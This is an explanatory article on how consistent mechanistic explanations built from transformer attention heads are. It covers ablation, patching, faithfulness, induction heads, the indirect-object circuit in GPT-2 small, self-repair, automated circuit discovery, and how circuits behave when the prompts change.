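# How consistent are mechanistic explanations built from individual attention heads?

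## What attention heads are, and what it means for an explanation to be consistent

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers inside a neural network to work out how it computes its outputs. Most of this work concerns transformers, the networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and nearly every other modern language model. A transformer contains many attention heads, which are small components that carry information from one place in a text to another. Researchers often explain a model's behaviour by assigning functions to individual heads, such as copying a name from earlier in the sentence. They then combine several of these heads into a circuit, a small set of model components and connections that is said to produce the behaviour.

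Every explanation built from individual attention heads comes from a particular model, a set of prompts, and a method for finding the heads that matter. It may not hold if the prompts, the text, the training run, or the method changes.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads that work in parallel, followed by one MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is still a standard test case, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities for the next token.

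Heads and MLP blocks do not overwrite the vectors. They add to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector at each token, the residual stream, as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every component reads from it and adds its result back. For layer $\ell$,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{(sum of the heads' outputs)} + \text{(output of the MLP block)}.$$

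This addition makes it possible to explain a model by its parts, because a researcher can split the final vector into the original token's vector plus one contribution from each component. A head in layer 9 can also directly read what a head in layer 2 wrote, since information stays in the stream until another component cancels it.

An MLP block processes each token position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each of the resulting numbers (the neurons) through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. Only the attention heads let one position affect another, so any explanation of how a model uses earlier words has to involve them.

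### One head by hand

At every position a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream, often 64 or 128 numbers long: a query, a key and a value. To update a given token, the head takes that token's query and compares it with the keys of the token itself and of all earlier tokens. The comparison is a dot product (multiply matching entries, then add up), divided by the square root of the vectors' length, $d$. A function called softmax turns these scores into weights that are positive and sum to one. The head then averages the values with those weights, and a last matrix stretches the average to the full width of the stream. With $X$ as the table of residual-stream vectors, one row per token, the whole head fits into one equation, which Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, give in nearly this form:

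$$\text{head}(X) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X\,W_Q W_K^{\top} X^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) X\, W_V W_O$$

The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ produce the queries, keys and values, and $W_O$ produces the output.

Suppose a toy head with four-entry vectors processes the prompt "cat sat down". The query at "down" is (2, 1, 0, 0), and the keys are (2, 0, 0, 0) for "cat", (0, 2, 0, 0) for "sat" and (0, 0, 0, 2) for "down". The dot products are 4, 2 and 0, and dividing them by √4 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, then divides each result by their total, 11.11. The weights are therefore about 0.67 on "cat", 0.24 on "sat" and 0.09 on "down".

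Suppose the values are (1, 0, 0, 0) for "cat", (0, 1, 0, 0) for "sat" and (1, 1, 0, 0) for "down". The weighted average is (0.67 + 0.09, 0.24 + 0.09, 0, 0), or (0.76, 0.33, 0, 0). The head multiplies this by $W_O$ and adds the result, two thirds of which came from "cat", to the stream at "down".

The four matrices work in pairs. $W_Q W_K^{\top}$, the QK circuit, determines where the head attends, and $W_V W_O$, the OV circuit, determines what it writes. (Each of these is a "circuit" inside a single head, a narrower use of the word than the one above.) In the toy head, changing the value of "cat" would change the output but not the three attention weights. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment in which they run the model once to record every head's attention weights, then run it again with those weights frozen. In the small attention-only models they studied,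 the scores for the next token then become a linear function of the input tokens.

The split also limits what one head can do. Elhage and colleagues describe a one-layer model in which a single head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The OV circuit receives only the source token, "keep", so whenever the head attends to "keep" it promotes both "mind" and "bay". The same head must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Testing it only on the two correct phrases would miss these errors and make the head seem more precise than it is.

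A head's four matrices are the same for every prompt, so the head always computes the same function. But a description such as "copies names" only summarizes how that function behaves on some range of inputs, and a different range may need a different summary.

### Why researchers explain models by their heads

The architecture divides each attention layer into discrete heads, so researchers don't have to decide where one ends and the next begins. The heads' outputs are added together, so a researcher can remove one and leave the others in the same layer running. Each head also produces an attention pattern, a table of weights from token to token that a person can read.

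That last advantage is weaker than it looked. Kadem and Zheng (2026) trace the history in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. Early studies found heads with patterns that resembled grammar, such as one linking a verb to its direct object ("baked" to "cake"), which made the patterns tempting to treat as explanations. Critics then showed that a very different set of attention weights could lead to the same prediction, and that deleting the tokens with the most weight often changed little. One reason for caution is that the weights sum to one on every prompt, so a head has a pattern even where its output makes no difference. Researchers still use patterns to guess what a head does, but they test the guess by intervening in the model.

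It is also unclear whether a single head is the right unit to explain. A polysemantic head does several unrelated jobs on different inputs, and *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) estimated that over 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small do at least two tasks. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) sets out the hypothesis of attention superposition, in which one attention function is spread over several heads that also carry other functions. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* lists three possible reasons why nobody can say what a given head does: the head may be polysemantic, it may be one piece of a distributed circuit, or the analyst may have divided the model in the wrong places.

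### Ablation, patching and faithfulness

Ablation means removing a component's contribution to see what changes. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over many inputs. Zero ablation is cruder because later layers may never have received a zero there during training, so some of the damage may come from the unusual input rather than the loss of the head. Ablation can also understate a head's importance, because later components sometimes compensate for its removal (self-repair).

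Patching replaces a component's activation (the numbers it outputs) with the activation it had on another input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) describes the standard procedure as three runs. For example, the clean prompt might be "The book on the table", which calls for a singular verb, and the corrupted prompt "The books on the table", which calls for a plural one. The researcher runs the model on each prompt and stores all the activations, then runs it a third time on one of the prompts with one component's activation swapped in from the other run. Putting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, while putting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour. Path patching is a finer version that swaps what passes along a single connection.

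Both methods test components. Faithfulness applies to a whole circuit, and measures how closely the circuit, run alone, reproduces the full model's behaviour on a task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, define it as a ratio. Let $M$ be the probability of singular verbs minus the probability of plural verbs. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{change in } M \text{ from corrupted to clean prompt, circuit only}}{\text{change in } M \text{ from corrupted to clean prompt, full model}}.$$

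"Circuit only" means that everything outside the circuit keeps its activations from the corrupted prompt. Suppose $M$ goes from −0.5 to 0.7 in the full model, a change of 1.2, and from −0.5 to 0.4 with the circuit alone, a change of 0.9. Faithfulness is then 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75. The best value is 1, and a circuit can score above 1 if the parts left out normally lower $M$.

Wu and colleagues found that a circuit with a good average ratio can still have ratios that vary wildly from one prompt to the next. The extreme values tend to occur where the full model's own change is small, because the ratio divides by that change. They regard most of this variation as harmless, but a good average doesn't show which prompts the circuit explains. Some authors also use "faithful" more strictly. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), it usually means that a circuit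 is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour.

### Measuring the overlap between two circuits

To check whether an explanation is consistent, researchers usually find a circuit under two different conditions and count how many components or connections the results share. The Jaccard index measures this overlap as the number of shared items divided by the number of items that appear in either set. If one circuit consists of heads A, B, C and D, and the other of C, D, E and F, they share two of six heads, so the index is 2/6, or about 0.33. The index is only a third even though half of each circuit recurs in the other, so two circuits with a moderate score can still have a fair amount in common.

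What counts as a high overlap depends on the size of the circuits and on how closely the method reproduces its own results. Two circuits that each contain a random tenth of a model's components will score about 0.05, and two that each contain a random half will score about 0.33. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade text, compared circuits found on two halves of the same data and got an overlap of 65 to 80%, against 5% or less for random connections. An overlap of 70% between circuits found on the original prompts and on a paraphrase is therefore about as good as that method can deliver.

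A low index is also ambiguous. Bayat Makou and colleagues report circuits that share limited structure and still carry out the same computation. Because the index measures only how many parts two circuits share, it may be low even when they use the same mechanism.

### Four things "consistent" can mean

Barez and colleagues use "stability" to mean that an explanation should hold across new random seeds, small changes in settings, and paraphrased inputs. For explanations built from heads, it is better to consider these kinds of robustness separately, because an explanation can have one and lack another.

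One kind of consistency is whether the same mechanism operates across the inputs of a single task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, require that most of the same units recur from one example of the task to the next; otherwise the averaged circuit is too noisy to describe anything. But it is hard to define a single task. Researchers generate most of their prompts from templates, fixed sentence patterns with slots for names or numbers, and a model may handle two templates differently even though a person would call them the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit from one variant of a task was faithful on all the other variants in fewer than half of the pairs tested.

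Extending the explanation to ordinary text as a whole, such as news, code, recipes, dialogue and tables, is a much bigger step. It requires that the role found on the task also describe what the head does the rest of the time. A head could copy names on every prompt of a name-copying test but mostly do something else on other text, and testing it on more name-copying prompts would not reveal this.

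Consistency can also be checked across retrained copies, which are models with the same architecture and data but a different random start. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ask whether two teams that follow the same training recipe end up with the same heads. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the third head in one copy to match the third head in another. Researchers therefore have to find each head's best match in the other copy before measuring how good that match is.

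Finally, the explanation may depend on the discovery method, since automated methods for finding circuits do not always find the same one. Li and Subramani ran two of them on the same tasks and models. The two circuits for a single task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23 when the units were heads and MLP blocks. One of the methods, applied to two different tasks, produced circuits with an index of 0.56, so the choice of method affected the result more than the choice of task did. The networks themselves may be part of the reason. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained networks small enough for every candidate explanation to be listed, and found that several different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour. In such cases, two methods can find different circuits that are both correct, but neither circuit is the only explanation.

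Which of these kinds of consistency matters depends on how the explanation will be used. Someone who wants to predict how one model will handle one kind of prompt can ignore retrained copies. Someone who wants to switch off a head to remove an unwanted behaviour needs to know what it does on ordinary text, because the head will be off there too. A claim about transformers in general has to hold across training runs.

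Specificity is whether a task's circuit matters more to that task than other tasks' circuits do, which is a separate property from consistency. Li and Subramani measure it by ablation. They take the accuracy a task loses when they remove its own circuit, and subtract the average loss when they remove the circuits of other tasks. If addition loses 60 percentage points without its own circuit and an average of 58 without another task's circuit, the gap is 2 points, and we learn very little about addition from its circuit. Such a circuit could still be perfectly consistent, because a component that every task needs will turn up on every prompt of every task, even though it doesn't help distinguish one task from another.

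## How heads are assembled into a circuit: induction and the indirect-object task

The smallest well-understood circuit has two attention heads. It continues a pattern from earlier in the text, so after "A B … A" it raises the score of B. Elhage and colleagues found it in small attention-only models and named the later head an induction head. A one-layer model can't contain this circuit, because the induction head has to read what the other head wrote in an earlier layer.

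### Induction, token by token

Suppose a story mentions "Dursley", which the model splits into the tokens "Durs" (A) and "ley" (B), and "Durs" appears again some sentences later.

1. At the first "ley", a previous-token head attends one position back and copies information about "Durs" into the residual stream. The vector at "ley" now holds two facts: the token is "ley", and "Durs" came before it.
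2. At the second "Durs", the induction head computes a query from the current token. Its keys depend on what the previous-token head wrote, so the best match is the key of the token that followed the earlier "Durs".
3. The induction head therefore attends to the first "ley", and its OV circuit copies "ley" into the stream at the second "Durs". This raises the score of "ley" as the next token.

The matching in step 2 takes only a little algebra. Let $t_j$ be the vector for the token at position $j$, and suppose the previous-token head puts all its attention on position $j-1$. By the time the induction head reads position $j$, the stream there holds

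$$x_j = t_j + t_{j-1}\,W_{OV}^{\text{prev}},$$

where $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ is the OV circuit of the previous-token head. The induction head's score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$, before scaling, is $x_i W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top}$. Multiplying this out gives several terms, and one of them is

$$t_i\, W_Q W_K^{\top}\,\big(t_{j-1}\,W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\big)^{\top}.$$

This term compares the current token with the token *before* position $j$. If the weights make the term large when the two tokens match, the head attends to the token that followed the current token last time. The rule works for any token, and Elhage and colleagues saw the same heads continue repeated sequences of random tokens.

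This is an example of key composition, in which an earlier head's output changes a later head's keys. In query composition, it changes the later head's queries. Both change where the later head attends, while value composition changes what it copies. For example, if one head moves information from each token to the next and a later head does the same, the pair moves information two positions forward, as though the model had an extra head with that pattern. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. Their ablations showed that virtual heads contributed little in a two-layer model, although they suspected that larger models might use them more.

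Because heads compose, a description of one head can leave out half of the mechanism. The induction head's attention pattern shows that it attends to "ley", but not that another head made the match possible.

In larger models, the weights are much harder to analyse in this way, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behaviour. They show the model a random sequence of tokens twice. During the repeat, they look for heads that attend to the token that followed the current one the first time and raise that token's score. Using random tokens rules out the simpler explanation that a head merely attends to words that would plausibly come next. They also argue that induction heads produce most of a model's in-context learning, which they define as its improvement in prediction later in a text. They had strong causal evidence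 for this in small attention-only models, but mainly correlations in large ones. Induction heads also appear in the next circuit, in a different role.

### The indirect-object task

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain from start to finish how GPT-2 small performs an ordinary language task. Given a prompt such as "When John and Mary went to the store ...", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. They made their prompts from 15 templates, with the names in either order, and filled the slots from lists of names, places and objects.

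The main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is a token's score before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts. A difference of 3.56 means the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John" ($e^{3.56} \approx 35$). GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts.

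Wang and colleagues claim that the model carries out a three-step algorithm:

1. Identify all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

### Path patching, from the output backwards

To find the heads behind each step, Wang and colleagues developed path patching. Ordinary patching swaps a head's output for every later component at once, so it can't separate what the head contributes directly from what it contributes through other heads. Path patching tests one route, from a sending head to a chosen receiver:

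1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". Store all the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with every head frozen at its original output, except the sender, which gets its output from the three-name prompt. The MLP blocks compute as usual. Record what now arrives at the receiver.
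3. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver this recorded input, and let everything after it respond. The fall in the logit difference measures how much the route matters.

The first receiver was the model's output at the last token, "to". Three heads caused a large fall: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero). They attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and raise the score of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called them name movers and checked that they copy names in general by passing the vectors of many names through each head's OV circuit. The same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the name they attend to.

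The name movers copy whatever they attend to, so their attention has to be directed to "Mary". Wang and colleagues next used the name movers' queries as the receiver and found four heads in layers 7 and 8. These heads attend from "to" back to the second "John" and change the queries so that the name movers attend less to "John", which is an example of query composition. They send information about which name to avoid and where it first appeared, and the position matters more. The logit difference was close to $2.31P + 0.99T$, where $P$ is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and $T$ is 1, 0 or −1 if the name information is correct, unrelated or reversed.

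Path patching into the values of those four heads traced the position information to earlier heads that are active at the second "John". Some of these attend to the first "John". Others are induction heads, which attend to "and", the token after the first "John". The induction heads depend on previous-token heads through key composition, so this circuit uses all three kinds of composition.

| Class | Heads | Job on "When John and Mary … John gave a drink to" |
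|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "and", record that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same thing by attending to "and" |
| S-inhibition ("S" is the subject, John) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to "to" and steer the name movers off "John" |
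| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Help to produce "Mary" if the name movers are gone |

An induction head in its usual role would predict "and" after the second "John", but later heads in this circuit use its output as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how that happens, and they took this reuse as a warning that a head's main function may not reveal its role in a particular task.

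The table also leaves out the MLP blocks, which stayed on throughout. Removing any one block did little harm, except in the first layer, but removing all the later blocks together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred "John". The 26 heads explain how information moves between the names, but they can't do the task without the MLP blocks.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

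Wang and colleagues tested the finished circuit by mean-ablating every head outside it, with averages taken over the three-name prompts. The original prompts all contain a repeated name, so an average over them would still carry the information that some name occurs twice, which is part of what the circuit is supposed to compute.

Faithfulness here is the gap between the full model's average logit difference and that of the circuit alone. The full model's average was 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, or 13%, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance.

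A circuit can pass this test and still miss half of the mechanism. Imagine a model with two separate circuits that each suffice for the task. Either one alone would be faithful, but an explanation that named only one would be wrong about what happens when that one fails. The completeness test therefore removes the same set of heads $K$ from both the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$, and checks that they still agree. With $F$ as the average logit difference, the incompleteness score is

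$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|,$$

and it should be small for every choice of $K$. There are far too many sets to try them all. The score was small when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or a whole class at once, but when they searched step by step for the most damaging set, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The sets they found mixed heads from several classes and had no clear interpretation, so the circuit is incomplete in a way that nobody could describe.

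Minimality requires every head in the circuit to contribute to its performance. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make that head matter. All 26 passed, but the threshold was low, at 1% of the original logit difference.

They also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few less clear-cut ones. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than that of the full circuit, which has twice as many heads. But it did much worse on completeness when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. Testing faithfulness alone would have given them no reason to include the backup heads.

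### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they removed all three name movers to check for copies they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the task to fail. With the name movers gone, heads that had contributed little wrote "Mary" to the output, and the negative heads pushed against it less. Wang and colleagues selected eight backup heads using a 2% cut-off that they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers on intact prompts.

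One possible cause of self-repair was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks with backups. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They removed whole attention layers, one at a time, on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. Later layers still compensated, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair. For layers in the middle of the network, where the effect was strongest, the compensation restored about 70% of the lost score.

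McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a component's importance. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to a token's score, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much the score changes when a researcher ablates the component and later components respond. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation should also disrupt anything that relies on the component.

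Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads and ordinary text. In Pythia-1B, an open model, they replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, over a million tokens. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's score and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct score, and ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, across several families of models, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. On some tokens, the model did better without the head.

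Part of this compensation comes from a normalization step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the transformer computes its scores. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division makes everything else in it larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

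Erasure is another source. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3 even though the head's direct effect was 1. Rushing and Nanda found small groups of neurons that did this, but the groups varied between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

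A broader cancellation between layers occurs even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of the seven model families they tested, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote, on nearly every token. They also showed that a layer adjusts the strength of its correction to the strength of the previous layer's output. In these models, a head's direct effect could overstate its contribution, because part of its output may disappear one layer later. The researchers did not find this reversal in GPT-2, so it doesn't affect the indirect-object circuit.

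Self-repair makes a head's measured importance depend on which other heads are intact. Suppose head P adds 2 to the logit difference, and head Q adds 2 only if P does not. Ablating P alone leaves the logit difference unchanged because Q then adds the 2 instead, and ablating Q alone changes nothing because P still adds it. But if P is already ablated, ablating Q lowers the logit difference by 2. Q therefore has no single importance score, and a method that tests one head at a time could discard both heads.

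Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is a less serious problem for finding circuits than it sounds. Finding a circuit only requires deciding whether each component belongs, a few components usually matter far more than the rest, and self-repair is rarely complete. Borderline heads are more of a problem, because whether they are included may depend on how well other components compensate. The argument is weakest for the name movers, where compensation was almost complete.

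The label "backup" depends on the task. Rushing and Nanda report that on more general text, the backup name movers sometimes move names even when the name movers are intact. They suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job, and that whichever comes first usually does it and removes the signal that it still needs doing. They also note that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have such replacements, which is evidence against this as a general account.

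### Automating the search

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand, and Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC treats the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP blocks, with an edge from each node to every later one that reads its output. For GPT-2 small, this graph has about 32,000 edges.

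ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, testing one edge at a time. It replaces the activation on that edge with its value from a corrupted prompt and measures how far the predictions move from those of the full model. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. If $G$ is the full model and $H$ is what remains of the graph so far, the score of edge $e$ is

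$$D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H \setminus e) - D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H).$$

If the score is below a threshold $\tau$, ACDC permanently removes the edge. Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on the Greater-Than task, in which the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. It kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. But ACDC tests each edge on the graph left by earlier removals, so the order of the tests can change the result, as it did in one of their experiments.

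Each of these tests needs its own run of the model, which becomes expensive. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced them with an estimate called edge attribution patching, or EAP. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which a performance measure $L$ changes as each activation changes. The score of an edge is the size of

$$(e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}},$$

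where $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{corr}}$ are the activations on the edge for the clean and corrupted prompts. In other words, EAP multiplies the change in the activation by the slope of $L$ at the clean prompt. Two forward runs and one backward run give the scores of all edges at once. The researcher averages them over many pairs of prompts and keeps the top $k$ edges.

EAP matched the hand-made circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, but its scores for individual edges were much less accurate. When Syed and colleagues compared these scores with real patching on a task about Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). For the edges with the largest errors, the slope was steep at the clean prompt but flattened toward the corrupted one, so EAP overestimated the effect.

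EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients) reduces this problem by averaging the slope at several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. Its score is $(e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\,\bar{g}$, where $\bar{g}$ is that average. According to the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), its purpose was to make the resulting circuits more faithful.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) shows that a circuit can contain nearly all the components of a known circuit and still be unfaithful if it lacks a crucial connection. On the indirect-object task, the smallest edge attribution patching (EAP) circuit that contained at least 90% of the hand-made circuit's components had a faithfulness of 0%. On Greater-Than, the equivalent figure was 51%.

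Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, worked out where the error in these estimates comes from. Let $\delta$ be the change in an activation, $\hat{\Delta}$ the estimate of its effect from the slope alone, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope itself changes. To a good approximation,

$$\text{true effect} \approx \hat{\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta.$$

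The second term depends on how the rest of the network responds to the patch. Earlier corrections used only the curvature at the patched component, which turned out to be almost unrelated to the error. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second term by the size of $\hat{\Delta}$ to get a reliability score. For example, if $\hat{\Delta}$ is 0.8 and the second term is −0.6, the score is 0.75 and the corrected estimate is 0.2. They suggest screening every component with the uncorrected estimate and correcting only those with a high score. On Llama-3.1-8B, a five-step version of their correction reduced the error by up to 82%.

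### The analyst's choices

ACDC and its successors automate only the search. An analyst still decides what to search for and how, and several of these decisions can change which heads the circuit includes.

Researchers first choose which prompts define the task. Wang and colleagues found the indirect-object circuit using sentences in which only one name occurs twice. When they added a sentence that also repeated "Mary", the model chose the wrong name on 23% of prompts.

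The corrupted prompts determine which information patching removes. Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate-token and induction heads with activations from prompts in which the position information was wrong. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. When they used prompts with a different repeated name in the same positions, the fall was less than 8% as large. An analyst who used only the second kind of prompt could have concluded that these heads hardly matter.

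The type of ablation can matter just as much. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers that other researchers had built to carry out a specified algorithm, so the correct circuits were known. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with activations from corrupted prompts. But zero ablation can mislead too. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing one head in Pythia-160M could raise the correct token's score even when the head had been contributing to it, because the zeros changed the size of the residual stream so much.

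The result also depends on how performance is measured. ACDC missed the negative name movers when it used the logit difference, since removing a head that lowers the logit difference looks like an improvement. It could find them with the KL divergence, which counts any change in the predictions as damage, but only when the threshold was very low. EAP can't use the KL divergence from the intact model, because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its slope there is zero and every edge would score zero.

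The threshold, or the value of $k$, sets the size of the circuit, and there is rarely a natural cutoff. Even the hand-made circuit has no settled size. *Interpretability in the Wild* lists 26 heads, but its abstract on the conference website gives 28. Conmy and colleagues and Syed and colleagues both judged their algorithms against hand-made circuits, which they acknowledge contain mistakes. An edge counted as an error in these comparisons may therefore be one that the original researchers missed.

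## The indirect-object circuit when the prompts change

When Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary to the indirect-object prompts, so that both names occurred twice, GPT-2 small's average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. With an extra sentence about John instead, it was 3.64, so the fall came from repeating "Mary" and not from the added length. When "Mary" was repeated, the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", and they did not explain why. They ran only the full model on these prompts, so it remained unclear whether the circuit would make the same mistakes.

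### When both names occur twice

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran both the model and the circuit on two variants of the task. Each variant adds words to the middle of "When John and Mary went to the store, … John gave a drink to":

- DoubleIO adds "Mary was happy", so both names occur twice. (IO stands for the indirect object, Mary.)
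- TripleIO adds "Mary was happy. Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" occurs three times and "John" twice.

The right answer is still "Mary", but the three-step algorithm removes every repeated name, which leaves no name to output in either variant. If it removed only the most frequent name, it would wrongly output "John" on TripleIO.

Neither the model nor the circuit failed in this way. These are the average logit differences on 200 prompts of each kind:

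| Prompts | Full model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, so the best value is 1. A score of 2.59 is a failure because the circuit is supposed to reproduce the model's behavior, including its uncertainty. On TripleIO, the model gives "Mary" about 3.4 times the probability of "John", while the circuit gives it about 24 times. The circuit omits something that weakens the model's preference for "Mary". Anyone who used the circuit to predict the model's behavior would therefore expect the model to do well on prompts where it had become unreliable.

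### S2 hacking

The circuit outperformed the model because of how researchers run a circuit on its own. Nainani and colleagues call this effect S2 hacking, after S2, the second occurrence of the subject ("John").

The circuit includes each head only at certain token positions. Its duplicate-token and induction heads count only at the second "John", since no other name was repeated in the original prompts. At every other position, the researcher replaces their outputs with averages. On a DoubleIO prompt, this knockout erases most of the evidence that "Mary" is repeated too, and the effect passes from head to head:

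1. In the full model, duplicate-token head 3.0 responds about equally to the two repeated names. In the circuit, it responds much more strongly to "John".
2. Induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 show the same shift.
3. S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model. In the circuit, the second "John" gets more than twice as much.
4. The name movers therefore steer away from "John" and copy "Mary".

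"John" is the wrong answer in every variant, so the knockout in effect gives the circuit the name to avoid. The knockout does the same on the original prompts, but it makes no difference there because "John" is the only repeated name. Testing on those prompts therefore could not have exposed the problem.

Two S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attended mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, which may be why GPT-2 small still usually chooses "Mary".

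### Reused heads, changed algorithm

To find out how the full model handles the variants, Nainani and colleagues restored some of the connections that the knockout had removed. The ones that mattered carried information from the extra occurrences of "Mary". The original circuit has 26 heads and 110 connections. The DoubleIO and TripleIO circuits use the same heads and keep all the original connections, but add 10 and 20 more, so the original connections make up 92% and 85% of the totals. The new circuits' logit differences were about 77% and 79% of the full model's. This is a little worse than the original circuit's result on its own prompts, but far better than its 129% and 259% on the variants.

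Nainani and colleagues call this strong generalization, meaning that the model solves the new prompts with its existing circuit plus a few more inputs. They have good evidence that the heads recur. They repeated the path patching across all the model's heads, since starting from the old circuit could have biased them toward high overlap. They found no new name movers, and the old S-inhibition heads again had the largest effects on the name movers' queries.

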